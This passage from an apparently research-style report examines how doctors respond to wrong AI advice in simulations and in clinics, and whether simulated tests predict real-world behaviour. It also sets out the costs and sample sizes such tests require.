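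The largest drops in performance are mostly in experiments that compared wrong advice with right advice. Three experiments measured performance without AI. Compared with that baseline, wrong advice lowered performance by 11 points in two of them and by 0 to 40 points in the third, depending on experience.

### Why intensive care doctors rejected more

The mammography results differ from those in the Imperial suite partly because the researchers measured different things. Festor and colleagues asked doctors whether they would stop the AI from giving its doses automatically, while the mammography researchers recorded the radiologist's own answer. People can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it, and in the suite, doctors' vasopressor doses shifted more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. If radiologists were asked whether an AI should be allowed to file its own report,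 they might likewise object more often than the accuracy figures suggest.

The most important difference is probably how obvious the errors were. Unsafe doses in the suite were extreme, while the errors in the Lahore trial were meant to be subtle. In the Michigan experiment, pneumonia was a believable diagnosis for an 80-year-old with trouble breathing. People seem to follow wrong advice more when it is plausible, but none of these experiments randomly varied the size of the error within the same case. The wrong estimates in the breast-imaging cases varied in size, but the analysis did not compare small errors with large ones.

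The AI's error rate is a weaker explanation. The AI was wrong in a third of cases in the suite and in 30% of the mammograms that followed the ten correct examples, yet the results were very different. In the Lahore trial, half of the cases in one group had flawed advice, and the doctors still did worse. However, none of these experiments tested the same advice at different error rates.

Recording a first answer before seeing the AI's advice makes a difference, but the effect may be modest. Festor and colleagues asked for doses before showing any advice, while the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the AI's category with the image. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even doctors deferred more to a language model when its suggestion came before their own judgement. However, among the veterinary radiologists described earlier,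 those who answered first did only 4 points better on cases the AI got wrong, which is too little to explain the large gap between the suite and the mammography experiment.

When people answer before seeing the AI's output, the AI's influence can also be harder to see. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe ten radiology residents who read mammograms alone and then with AI. The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, they usually said it was because they trusted the AI, not because they had looked at the image again. A doctor who keeps the same answer but feels surer of it may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

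The evidence is clearest for experience, because three experiments compared people with different levels of it on the same cases. In all three, more experienced readers were less affected by wrong advice. Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the consistent results are persuasive.

But experience doesn't explain the high rejection rate in the suite, because junior doctors there stopped nearly as much unsafe advice as seniors. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were also badly misled. Most likely, experience helps when an error takes skill to detect. Spotting a very large overdose takes little skill, so juniors catch it too. In the breast-imaging cases, someone had already described the finding in words, and an advanced trainee could check the estimate against a familiar rule. Reading a mammogram is harder,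 and the most experienced radiologists may have been unsure enough of what they saw to defer to the AI.

The remaining explanation, the setting, is the hardest to test with existing results. Doctors might be more careful when they walk round a patient and examine the monitor, or when a researcher is present. The voice study was more interactive than any of the written-case studies, and its doctors still seemed to shift towards wrong suggestions. But it also used a different task and the AI's own errors, so it can't settle the question.

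Researchers could separate the effect of the setting from the effect of error size by using the same patients in four conditions: extreme and moderate errors, each in the suite and on a screen. If doctors stopped, say, 85% of the extreme errors and 50% of the moderate ones in both places, the setting would matter little for this decision, and most of the testing could move to a screen. If the rates for the same errors differed between the suite and the screen, the cheaper screen test would be misleading. None of the published experiments described here has made this comparison.

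### What training, explanations and nudges change

Wrong advice still misled doctors in the Lahore trial who had taken a 20-hour course. Students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment did worse with wrong advice than with none, even though they had been warned to double-check it. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the training or warning, so we can't tell whether either reduced the harm. Cusacovich and colleagues cite other randomised evidence that doctors may benefit more from language models after AI training. But that evidence is about overall performance, which can improve because doctors make better use of good advice, even if they catch no more errors.

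The differences between junior and senior readers give more support to clinical training than to AI training as a protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors in general about as much as biased thinking does, and that attempts to train doctors out of their biases have had inconsistent results. Bias training can't help a doctor recognise a harmless artery variation if they don't know what one looks like.

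The evidence on explanations is also mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points with an answer that had little or no explanation and by 2.5 points with a ranked list of five diagnoses, but either gain could be due to chance.

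The paper concludes that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but its results give little support to this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw the answer alone. GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave only an answer (75%). When the researchers kept only the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Better answers could therefore explain much of the gain, though reasoning may still have some benefit, because that analysis used fewer cases and left out some where AI help mattered most.

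When the AI was wrong, results were worst with the ranked list. Radiologists gave the list's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. Some of these AI errors were on different cases from the errors in the other formats, so the list format may not explain the difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that showing doctors several options will make them think more independently.

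Sivaraman and colleagues tested that assumption in their sepsis experiment. They expected less prescriptive advice to leave doctors more room to reason. But doctors chose a best treatment 56% of the time with the single recommendation described earlier, 48% when given two or three options to consider, and 43% when given options to avoid. None of the three formats was significantly better or worse than no advice. Advice about what to avoid can also mislead people. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, doctors chose those treatments 4% of the time, compared with 16% without advice.

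Several doctors who saw a single recommendation wrote that it made them think harder about the case, and one felt that someone was judging the decision. A few who saw several options found it frustrating to get opposing suggestions with similar confidence. These comments may explain why the simpler format did better, but only a handful of participants made them.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people that help explain the mixed results. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A highlighted sentence in a contract meets this condition if it proves the answer, but a heatmap on an X-ray usually doesn't, because the clinician still has to read the X-ray.

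The same paper describes "cognitive forcing", which interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. It has reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have, but answering first can't help much if the answer is a guess. Three versions failed in an experiment where 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent, particularly among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thought.

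The most encouraging result is the 7.6-point gain in the Lahore group's nudge trial, described earlier, among doctors who saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and traffic-light ratings of its advice. According to the trial's registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors saw the accuracy figure first, as an anchor, and then a colour beside each recommendation. No group received error-free advice, so the trial can't show how much ChatGPT's errors still harmed the doctors' performance.

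Calling this a nudge is slightly misleading, because a red light gives the doctor new information about that particular recommendation. The ratings came from language models, and the researchers had planted the errors. Other models may easily detect an error that a person has inserted into a sound answer. They are more likely to miss one that ChatGPT makes by itself, since models often learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. A wrong diagnosis could then get a green light, making doctors trust it more. Before a hospital relies on such ratings, it should test them on errors the product has actually made and count how many get a green light.

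## Checking whether simulated behaviour predicts behaviour at work

A hospital told that doctors stopped 83% of dangerous doses in a simulation suite will want to know how many its own doctors would stop on a busy ward six months after it buys the product. How useful the 83% figure is for estimating this depends on whether the scenario resembled the work, whether people behaved in it as they do at work, and whether its results predict what happens later.

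A simulation can succeed on one of these points and fail on the next. In the potassium scenario, the bay, the monitor and the blood results could be exact copies of real ones, but doctors might read the results more carefully than usual because they know a researcher is recording them. Even if they behaved as usual, the number of unsafe insulin orders might not predict how many patients would be harmed, because a pharmacist or nurse on a real ward could stop an unsafe order.

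*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes validation as collecting evidence on whether the interpretations, uses and decisions based on a result are appropriate. So a simulation is valid only for a particular purpose. It might be good enough for choosing between two screen layouts, since its distortions would probably affect both similarly, but useless for forecasting how many patients a year will get a wrong dose.

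### Why a realistic room is not enough

Physical realism is easy to see and buy, but it doesn't guarantee natural behaviour or accurate predictions. In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) cite several studies in which a simulator's fidelity seemed to make no difference to how well it taught. According to *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation*, they proposed replacing "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", which is how well the simulated task matches the real one. In an example from *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, trainees use a chicken breast to practise guiding a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound. It looks nothing like a patient, but it behaves enough like one under ultrasound for them to learn the skill.

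Those studies measured learning, not prediction, but the same reasoning applies to testing an AI. The simulation has to reproduce whatever makes people accept or question advice at work, which may not be visible in the room. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* includes the feelings, thoughts and behaviour that a simulation produces in its definition of fidelity. *Sociological Fidelity in Healthcare Simulation* (Brazil, 2022) adds power, hierarchy and professional boundaries, and warns that lessons from team training may not carry over to practice without them. A junior doctor who rejects a dose recommended by an AI in front of an actor might accept the same dose if a consultant had already approved it, and a more lifelike mannequin would not reveal this.

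People who know they are taking a test may behave much the same whether they take it at work or elsewhere. In *Radiologist Self-training*, 335 Australian radiologists completed 562 readings of mammogram test sets, some at workshops and some in their own clinics. Overall, their performance did not differ significantly between the two places. This is weak evidence, because the radiologists weren't randomly assigned to a place.

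The table lists the main differences between a test and ordinary work, with their likely effects.

| In the test | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| AI errors are much more common | Too few missed errors, too many unnecessary overrides |
| People know that someone is watching | Probably too few missed errors, though the lack of real consequences may have the opposite effect |
| There is little hurry or interruption | Probably too few missed errors |
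| Participants are volunteers | Unclear |
| People use the AI for only one session | Unclear, because trust, skill and knowledge of the AI's weaknesses can all change later |

### When errors turn up too often

The best evidence on the frequency of errors comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Cancers made up about 1% of their cases during the experiment, up from about 0.3%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session that lasted about three hours. Half of these cases were cancers.

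| | At work, about 1% cancers | In the laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed at work. The radiologists were more reluctant to flag a case at work, where their signal-detection criterion (c) was about 0.2, compared with −0.3 in the laboratory. They may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue at work, where their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. But d′ depends partly on false alarms, and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

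Evans and colleagues couldn't change the frequency of cancer while keeping everything else the same. Radiologists would have noticed a clinic where half the women had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would have required thousands of healthy mammograms. Interruptions or tiredness at work could therefore explain part of the gap. Low motivation probably can't, because the radiologists thought the planted mammograms belonged to real patients.

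An AI's effect can also look different when cancer is common among the test cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 mammograms from past screening in Sweden, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI.

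| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 98% |
| Laboratory, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Laboratory, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

In the laboratory, the AI appeared to make radiologists miss more cancers. Its threshold suited ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer cases than radiologists who were seeing cancer half the time, and they moved towards its level. In ordinary screening, where radiologists caught 61% of cancers, moving towards the AI's level would mean catching more. The AI's effect on missed cancers may therefore be the opposite of what the laboratory test showed. This interpretation rests on only three readers, two of whom were study authors, and they lacked the earlier images and patient histories that help radiologists in practice.

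Experiments that varied an AI's accuracy suggest a similar effect, although a rare AI error is not the same as a rare cancer. In Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues' *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), about 200 online workers looked for a T among similar shapes, while a mock AI drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified. The AI's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across groups. Nearly everyone noticed boxes around the wrong shape when the AI was often wrong, but workers whose AI was right 95% of the time noticed fewer of them. When the AI failed to mark a T, workers in every group found it less than 70% of the time, compared with about 74% for people who had no AI.

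The size of this effect is uncertain. In a follow-up experiment by Matzen and colleagues, people again tended to notice fewer errors when the AI was more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that people rejected wrong advice less often when the automation was more reliable, but only in one comparison, among people using a highly transparent display. The overall effect was not significant.

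Whether a planted error rate is realistic also depends on the kind of error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled results from studies of AI on real screening mammograms. Depending on its threshold, the AI missed cancers in 0.02% to 0.12% of examinations and gave false positives in 11% to 72%. A test in which the AI misses a cancer in a quarter of cases would therefore show this error at least 200 times as often as those studies did, while false positives in a quarter of cases could be realistic.

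A test with very frequent planted errors is also unsuitable for judging whether the product helps overall. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that automated advice may be worse than none if it is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time. The AI was right in 67% of cases in the Imperial suite and in 50% of cases for the Lahore doctors who received flawed advice. Matzen and colleagues found that even a very inaccurate AI could help, so the threshold probably varies by task. Still, a team's average score in such a test is a poor guide to its score with the real product.

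The radiologists' results suggest how much error frequency could matter. If the Imperial doctors' d′ and c changed as much between the suite and a ward as the radiologists' did between the laboratory and the clinic, the doctors would stop about 62% of unsafe recommendations instead of 83%, and about 22% of safe ones instead of 29%. This is not a forecast, because judging a dose is very different from searching an image. But a simulation could have a reassuring stop rate and still miss more than half of the errors that would get through at work.

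### Observation, pressure, volunteers and time

People can also do worse in a test than at work. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports that nine experienced radiologists performed better in the clinic, and differed less from each other, than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory. Being watched may make people more careful, but they may also try less hard when a mistake can't harm a patient.

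Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest another reason for results like this. In two earlier studies where sensitivity was higher in the clinic, readers had computer aids or extra images there that they didn't have in the test. Soh and colleagues gave ten expert readers sets of 200 mammograms that they had previously read at work, and in most comparisons gave them the same information they had had then. Agreement between the test and the original decisions was between 0.69 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This was almost as high as the agreement of 0.77 between two sittings of an identical test by another five readers.

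Soh and colleagues also saw signs that sensitivity was higher in the test than at work. Their choice of cases may have contributed. They aimed to include ten cancers in each set that the reader had found at work and ten that the same reader had missed. A reader who had missed half the cancers in a set at work had plenty of room to improve, even if the test conditions made no difference.

Testers can study some effects of observation directly. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, three of those times with AI results that were deliberately wrong in 12 cases. They varied whether the radiologists thought the AI's results would be kept on record. A hospital could use a similar comparison to find out whether its staff defer more to an AI when they expect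 someone to check for disagreements.

*Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* says that complacency about automation gets worse when people are tired, overloaded or facing a complex situation. That would make results from a calm simulation too optimistic. But experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, so testers shouldn't subtract a fixed amount from the score to correct for it. If interruptions are normal at work, testers can add the same interruptions to half the scenarios and compare the scores with those from the other half.

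Volunteers may be unusually interested in AI, which could make them either better at recognising its errors or more willing to trust it. Recruiting a whole department, as Evans and colleagues did, is safer. If that isn't possible, testers can at least compare volunteers with other staff on experience, shifts and previous use of AI.

The effects of time are harder to predict. After months with a reliable product, staff may stop checking it and their own skills may weaken, but they may also learn where it tends to fail and get better at catching those errors. A single session can't show which change will be larger. Shaikh and Eppich call for studies that follow people from simulation training into practice with real AI systems, which would also help answer this question.

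### What links simulation to events in real care

The children's intensive care unit in London compared the 44 latent threats from its simulations with 1,946 incidents that staff had reported between 2007 and 2015. Only 24 incidents, about 1%, resembled one of these threats, and 34 of the threats never appeared in the incident reports.

The unit's researchers concluded that simulation could find important threats that ordinary reporting misses. That is plausible because staff don't report everything, but some of the threats may have been too rare or too minor to cause an incident, and the unit may have fixed others. The simulations and the reports also covered different kinds of work. Medication accounted for 64% of the incidents that reviewers could classify, mostly record-keeping errors and spillages of controlled drugs, but only 7% of the threats from simulated emergencies.

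The clearest successful predictions were about supplies. In one simulation, the unit had run out of a type of tubing for measuring carbon dioxide in a patient's breath. The unit changed its ordering, but staff later reported three similar shortages. Paper for recording heart rhythms also ran out in a simulation and then twice more in real care. These cases show that simulation can reveal problems that recur, but not how accurate its predictions are in general.

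Research on individuals compares their performance in a simulator with their performance at work. Researchers who searched the literature up to February 2013 examined 11,628 articles and found only 33 studies, with 1,203 participants in all, that made this comparison using patient-related outcomes. In a later study, *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia*, the same candidates were assessed in simulation and with real patients. Their scores on the two assessments had a correlation of about 0.5. Candidates who passed the simulated assessment had 7.9 times the odds of passing the real one compared with those who failed it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 24.2). The simulated assessment therefore helped predict the real result, but it would have misjudged some candidates.

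Reviews of simulation training examine whether patients do better after staff have practised, not whether behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour at work. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings* found only four studies that tried to measure effects on patients. A more recent review, *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, describes the evidence as still limited, mostly from small, single-site studies. Even strong evidence that training helps patients wouldn't show that test scores predict behaviour, because training can help all staff even if their scores don't predict who will make mistakes later.

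The closest precedent for testing an AI product is a test of prescribing software by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates American hospitals. Hospitals enter drug orders for simulated patients and check whether their software warns about dangerous ones. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the test's designers based the orders on real errors that had seriously harmed or killed patients. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* cites a study by Leung and colleagues in which each 5% increase in a hospital's score was associated with a 43% lower rate of preventable harm from drugs, or about four fewer cases per 100 admissions (95% confidence interval 1 to 7).

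This is unusually direct evidence that a simulated test can predict harm, but the relationship can't hold across the whole range of scores. The figures imply a starting rate of about ten cases per 100 admissions, so three 5% increases in the score would prevent more cases than occurred. Hospitals with better software may also be safer for other reasons. Most importantly for human-AI teams, the test checks whether a warning appears, not whether the doctor heeds it.

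Hospitals can also test software together with its users before launch. *Human factors and systems simulation methods to optimize peri-operative EHR design* (Dubé, Hron and colleagues, 2025) describes how a children's hospital tested a new electronic health record. Sessions with individual staff produced 324 recommendations, and simulations with whole teams in clinics and operating rooms brought the total to 475. These helped the hospital fix serious problems before launch, but the number of recommendations doesn't show how many errors staff would otherwise have made. To find out whether its predictions were right, the hospital would have to compare them with the problems that appeared after launch, which is difficult when it has rightly fixed the worst predicted problems already.

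### How doctors respond to AI in real clinics

The simulations discussed earlier mostly suggest that wrong advice misleads some doctors, but a field trial seems more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it before seeing a specialist. The analysis included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes when they hadn't used it.

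Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify, from doctors' notes, which patients had used the chatbot. It did no better than chance. The notes for patients who had and hadn't used the chatbot also didn't differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content.

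The evidence is weaker than that, because doctors could follow many of the chatbot's errors without changing the notes much. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors follow half of those errors. Then 2.5% of the notes would contain an error caused by the chatbot, and comparing all the notes would probably not reveal the effect. When the chatbot is right, a doctor who adopts its diagnosis may write the same note as one who reached it independently. The same doctors also saw patients from different groups, so any habits they picked up from the chatbot's reports could have affected their notes on the other patients.

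In a separate comparison of the chatbot's reports with doctors' notes, 66.7% of the chatbot's diagnoses substantially agreed with the doctor's. Most of the remaining cases had no doctor's note to compare. Reports and notes disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases, so when there was a note, they agreed at least 92% of the time. This could be because both were usually right, or because doctors followed the chatbot. In the Madrid voice study, researchers could separate these explanations because they ran the AI in every consultation and hid its suggestions in some. Tao and colleagues had no hidden reports for their control group.

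The shorter consultations are another reason for caution, because a doctor who relies on the chatbot's history may ask fewer questions, and the notes won't show what those questions would have revealed. Doctors in the trial read the reports on patients' phones so that they couldn't copy text into their notes. A hospital that puts the same report inside its record system could get different results.

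The simulation predicted the quality of the chatbot's reports fairly well. Before the trial, experts rated the reports on simulated patients at 4.56 out of 5 for history, 4.67 for diagnosis and 4.23 for tests. For real patients, the ratings were 4.73, 4.49 and 4.55, although these left out cases where the doctor's notes disagreed with the report. The simulation couldn't predict how doctors would respond to the reports, because no doctors used them during the simulation.

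Doctors often override ordinary prescribing alerts because they have learned from experience that many are irrelevant, whereas people in some experiments follow AI advice too readily. An experiment in which doctors use a new and mostly accurate AI can't show how they will treat its warnings after months of false alarms.

Even if a hospital tests the same product and staff before and after launch, the comparison may be misleading because the AI's performance can change. Kopanitsa excluded AI systems that developers had retrained or adjusted during the study, but the performance of the remaining four still changed. Their risk estimates became less accurate, often before they became detectably worse at ranking patients by risk. If an AI makes more errors after launch, good doctors should override it more often. A simulation could then seem to have underestimated overrides even if it correctly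 measured how doctors respond to each kind of advice.

Wrong advice is also harder to identify at work than in a simulation. Kopanitsa points out that records of patients' outcomes are often late or incomplete, and that the AI can influence those outcomes. For example, if a doctor prevents sepsis by acting on an AI's warning, the warning may later look like a false alarm.

### How to check a test's predictions

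The easiest check is to ask people who do the job to rate the simulation's realism. Straight after a scenario, testers can ask them whether the information, interruptions, colleagues and AI matched their normal work, and whether they would have made the same decision there. Separate questions are more useful than one overall rating because they show what to change. But people can only rate differences they notice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their radiologists became more willing to flag cases without realising it, which a questionnaire would not have detected.

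Repeating the test shows how consistent the results are. Testers can bring the same people back after a few weeks, with new cases of similar difficulty. If individual doctors' scores change a lot between sessions, no single session can predict their behaviour at work very well. The standard formula for this is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the simulation × consistency at work)

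The consistency of behaviour in the simulation, or at work, is the correlation between two measurements of the same people in that setting. If both consistencies are 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship between simulation and work would produce an observed correlation of only 0.5. Sessions several months apart can also show changes in trust or skill. To separate the AI's effects from those of retaking the test, testers then need a comparison group that hasn't used the AI.

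Testers can also check a simulation by rebuilding known incidents, as the designers of the Leapfrog test did. If several doctors at a hospital have accepted the same kind of wrong advice, a realistic scenario should mislead at least some of their colleagues. If nobody makes the mistake, the scenario may lack the pressure or distraction that contributed to it. Because testers chose the incident for its bad outcome, they shouldn't expect everyone to repeat the mistake, and they should include similar cases in which staff caught the error. They should also change identifying details so that participants don't recognise the incident.

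The strongest check is to register predictions before launch and compare them with what happens afterwards. The ranges in this invented example are for an AI that recommends drug doses.

| Prediction before launch | Evidence after launch | Result that would count against the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors will stop 75% to 90% of unsafe recommendations | Experts review a random sample of accepted and overridden advice | A rate clearly below 75% |
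| Doctors will stop 20% to 35% of safe recommendations | The same review | A rate clearly outside this range |
| Junior doctors will ask for help more often than seniors | Records of calls for advice | No difference, or the reverse |
| Doctors will stop less unsafe advice after six months | Reviews of samples from the first and sixth months | A steady or rising rate |

Registering the predictions matters because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. If doctors rarely override the AI, its makers can say its advice is good, and critics can say doctors have stopped checking it. Researchers need the experts' reviews as well as the override log to tell which explanation is right.

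Experts may need to review large samples. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 unsafe ones. If doctors stopped 17 of those, the 95% confidence interval for their stop rate would run from about 62% to 97%, which is too wide to confirm that the simulation was accurate. Experts can find more unsafe advice by including more recommendations that called for large dose changes or that another doctor later reversed, then adjusting the results to account for the uneven sampling. The hospital should also record software updates, missing data and delays, so that it can tell whether the AI or the doctors changed.

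In some jobs, testers can plant errors in real work instead of simulating the work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice, and argues that these should become standard practice. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could plant mammograms with known diagnoses as a routine quality check. In their experiment, radiologists learned that a case was planted when they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and the researchers kept planted cases out of the official results.

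This works for mammograms because a fictitious case can wait in a reading queue without affecting a patient. A false recommendation at a real patient's bedside would be much more dangerous. Drills also have to be infrequent to measure normal behaviour. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study each saw an average of about eight planted cases in nine months, which was enough to measure the group but not each person. More frequent drills would measure individuals better, but could make errors so common that people stop behaving normally.

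## Setting the budget, the sample size and the level of realism

Most of the cost of a simulation is people's time. *The surprising costs of on-site surgical team CRM training* (Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) itemises the costs of half-day sessions at a Dutch university hospital, in which a surgeon, an anaesthetist and three assistants practised two emergencies in their own operating theatre.

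| Item | Cost of a four-hour session |
|---|---|
| Revenue lost from surgery not done | €8,000–12,000 |
| Pay for the five participants | €1,900 |
| Two instructors | €879 |
| Running the theatre | €800 |
| Simulation software | €90 |
| Syringes, tubes and other supplies | €41 |
| Mannequin, with its price spread over ten years | €33 |
| Total | €11,743–15,743 |

The mannequin accounts for less than 0.3% of the total cost. The extra cost of a session is lower than the total, at €9,043 to €13,043, because the hospital would have paid the staff and run the theatre anyway. Moving to a simulation centre wouldn't save much, because the surgeon still couldn't operate on patients during the session. Sessions outside working hours would avoid most of the lost revenue, but staff would earn more per hour.

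Some teams cost less to put through a simulation. *Costs of hospital trauma team simulation training* followed 81 trauma teams in a Finnish hospital. According to Verhoeff and colleagues, a two-hour session cost €1,220 per team, excluding lost revenue. *Implementation of a multi-site neonatal simulation improvement program* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tracked a year-long Californian programme in which hospitals rehearsed resuscitating newborn babies on their own units. It cost an average of $39,211 per hospital, mostly for staff time, which ranged from 233 to 534.5 hours per site. Excluding the cost of designing the programme lowered the average only to $35,645, so a hospital that uses existing scenarios would still have to pay for most of the work.

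Building a simulation centre can cost millions of dollars. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings* cites one that cost $3.8 million to build and $1.5 million a year to run. Hippe, Umoren and colleagues (2020), in *A targeted systematic review of cost analyses for implementation of simulation-based education*, describe an American surgical skills programme that cost $4.2 million to set up and about $476,000 a year after that. They also found that costs are difficult to compare across studies because researchers count them so differently.

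Most studies of simulation training don't report what it cost. *Cost* (Zendejas, Wang and colleagues, 2013) found 967 studies that compared simulation training with something else, and only 59 of them (6.1%) reported any cost. Of those 59, 42 gave the price of equipment such as the simulator, six gave staff pay and one gave the cost of taking people away from their work. The published figures therefore mostly cover equipment, which was one of the smallest items in the Dutch budget. Reporting may not have improved much since. *Practicing for life* cites a review in which the cost was reported for 14 of 38 models for practising children's surgery, and another in which it was reported for 29 of 262 simulations in poorer countries.

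### A budget for one test

All these figures are for training. A test of an AI with its users also needs validated errors, ethics review and analysis. Xu and colleagues deliberately left research time out of their total. The Imperial simulation needed two researchers in the room for every doctor, one to play the nurse and one to record answers. It also needed a pilot with specialists and approval from the university and the national research authority. Ethics review can be lighter. A hospital committee in Madrid decided that the voice-assistant study with AI-played patients didn't need approval because it involved no real patients or care.

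The budget below is for an invented test with 40 doctors, who each spend an hour in a simulation suite and see two unsafe recommendations. The hours are guesses. The hourly rates come from the Dutch hospital: €150 for a specialist, €55 for an assistant and €200 for an operating theatre. The budget uses the assistant rate for researchers and the actor, and the theatre rate for the suite.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
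|---|---|---|
| Writing six cases, each with safe and unsafe advice | 60 specialist hours | €9,000 |
| Validation by eight specialists | 24 specialist hours | €3,600 |
| Ethics application and consent forms | 40 researcher hours | €2,200 |
| Dry runs with four doctors | 4 hours of doctors and suite, 8 of staff | €1,840 |
| Analysis | 100 researcher hours | €5,500 |
| **Fixed costs** | | **€22,140** |
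| Doctor's time | 1 hour each | €150 |
| Actor and recorder | 2 hours per doctor | €110 |
| Suite and mannequin | 1 hour per doctor | €200 |
| Recruiting, scheduling and scoring | 3 researcher hours per doctor | €165 |
| **Cost per doctor** | | **€625** |
| **Total for 40 doctors** | | **€47,140** |

Each of the 80 responses to unsafe advice costs about €590. With 300 doctors, the total rises to about €210,000, but the cost per response falls to about €350 because the cases need to be written and validated only once. Lost revenue would add to the total if the doctors left paying work to take part.

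A day on an ordinary ward at the Dutch hospital costs €600 to €800, so the 40-doctor test costs as much as 59 to 79 days of ward care. A hospital that expects to use a dosing AI thousands of times a year could easily lose more than the price of the test to an undetected fault.

Hiring professional actors adds modestly to the cost of a simulation. *Assessment of emergency medicine residents* cites a study that paid eight actors $25 an hour to pose as patients in an emergency department. Training them and running 17 interviews cost between $2,037 and $3,100, or roughly $120 to $180 per interview, though these prices are old.

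### How many responses are enough

In the Imperial simulation, 38 sessions of about an hour produced 76 responses to unsafe advice, or half a doctor-hour for each response. How many a test needs depends on how precisely the testers want to know the stop rate:

responses needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Testers need 3.84 × p(1 − p) / E² responses, where p is the expected rate and E is the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a stop rate of 83% to within 3 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.83 × 0.17 / 0.0009, or about 600 responses, which 300 doctors can provide if each faces two unsafe recommendations. With 76 responses, the margin is about 8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses.

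Few decisions require a margin of error as small as 3 points. If a hospital will go ahead as long as doctors stop at least 70% of extreme errors, the Imperial result is already good enough, because even the wider interval given earlier starts at 71%. Testers should first identify the decision, then work out how much precision it requires.

The figure of 300 doctors assumes that one response reveals nothing about the same doctor's next one. In practice, a doctor who stops the first unsafe dose is probably more likely than average to stop the second. To allow for this, testers multiply the number of responses by a "design effect":

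design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of unsafe recommendations each doctor sees, and ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same doctor. ρ is 0 if the responses are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The table shows roughly how many doctors a test needs for a margin of 3 points.

| Unsafe recommendations per doctor | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 360 | 450 |
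| 6 | 100 | 200 | 350 |
| 12 | 50 | 160 | 325 |

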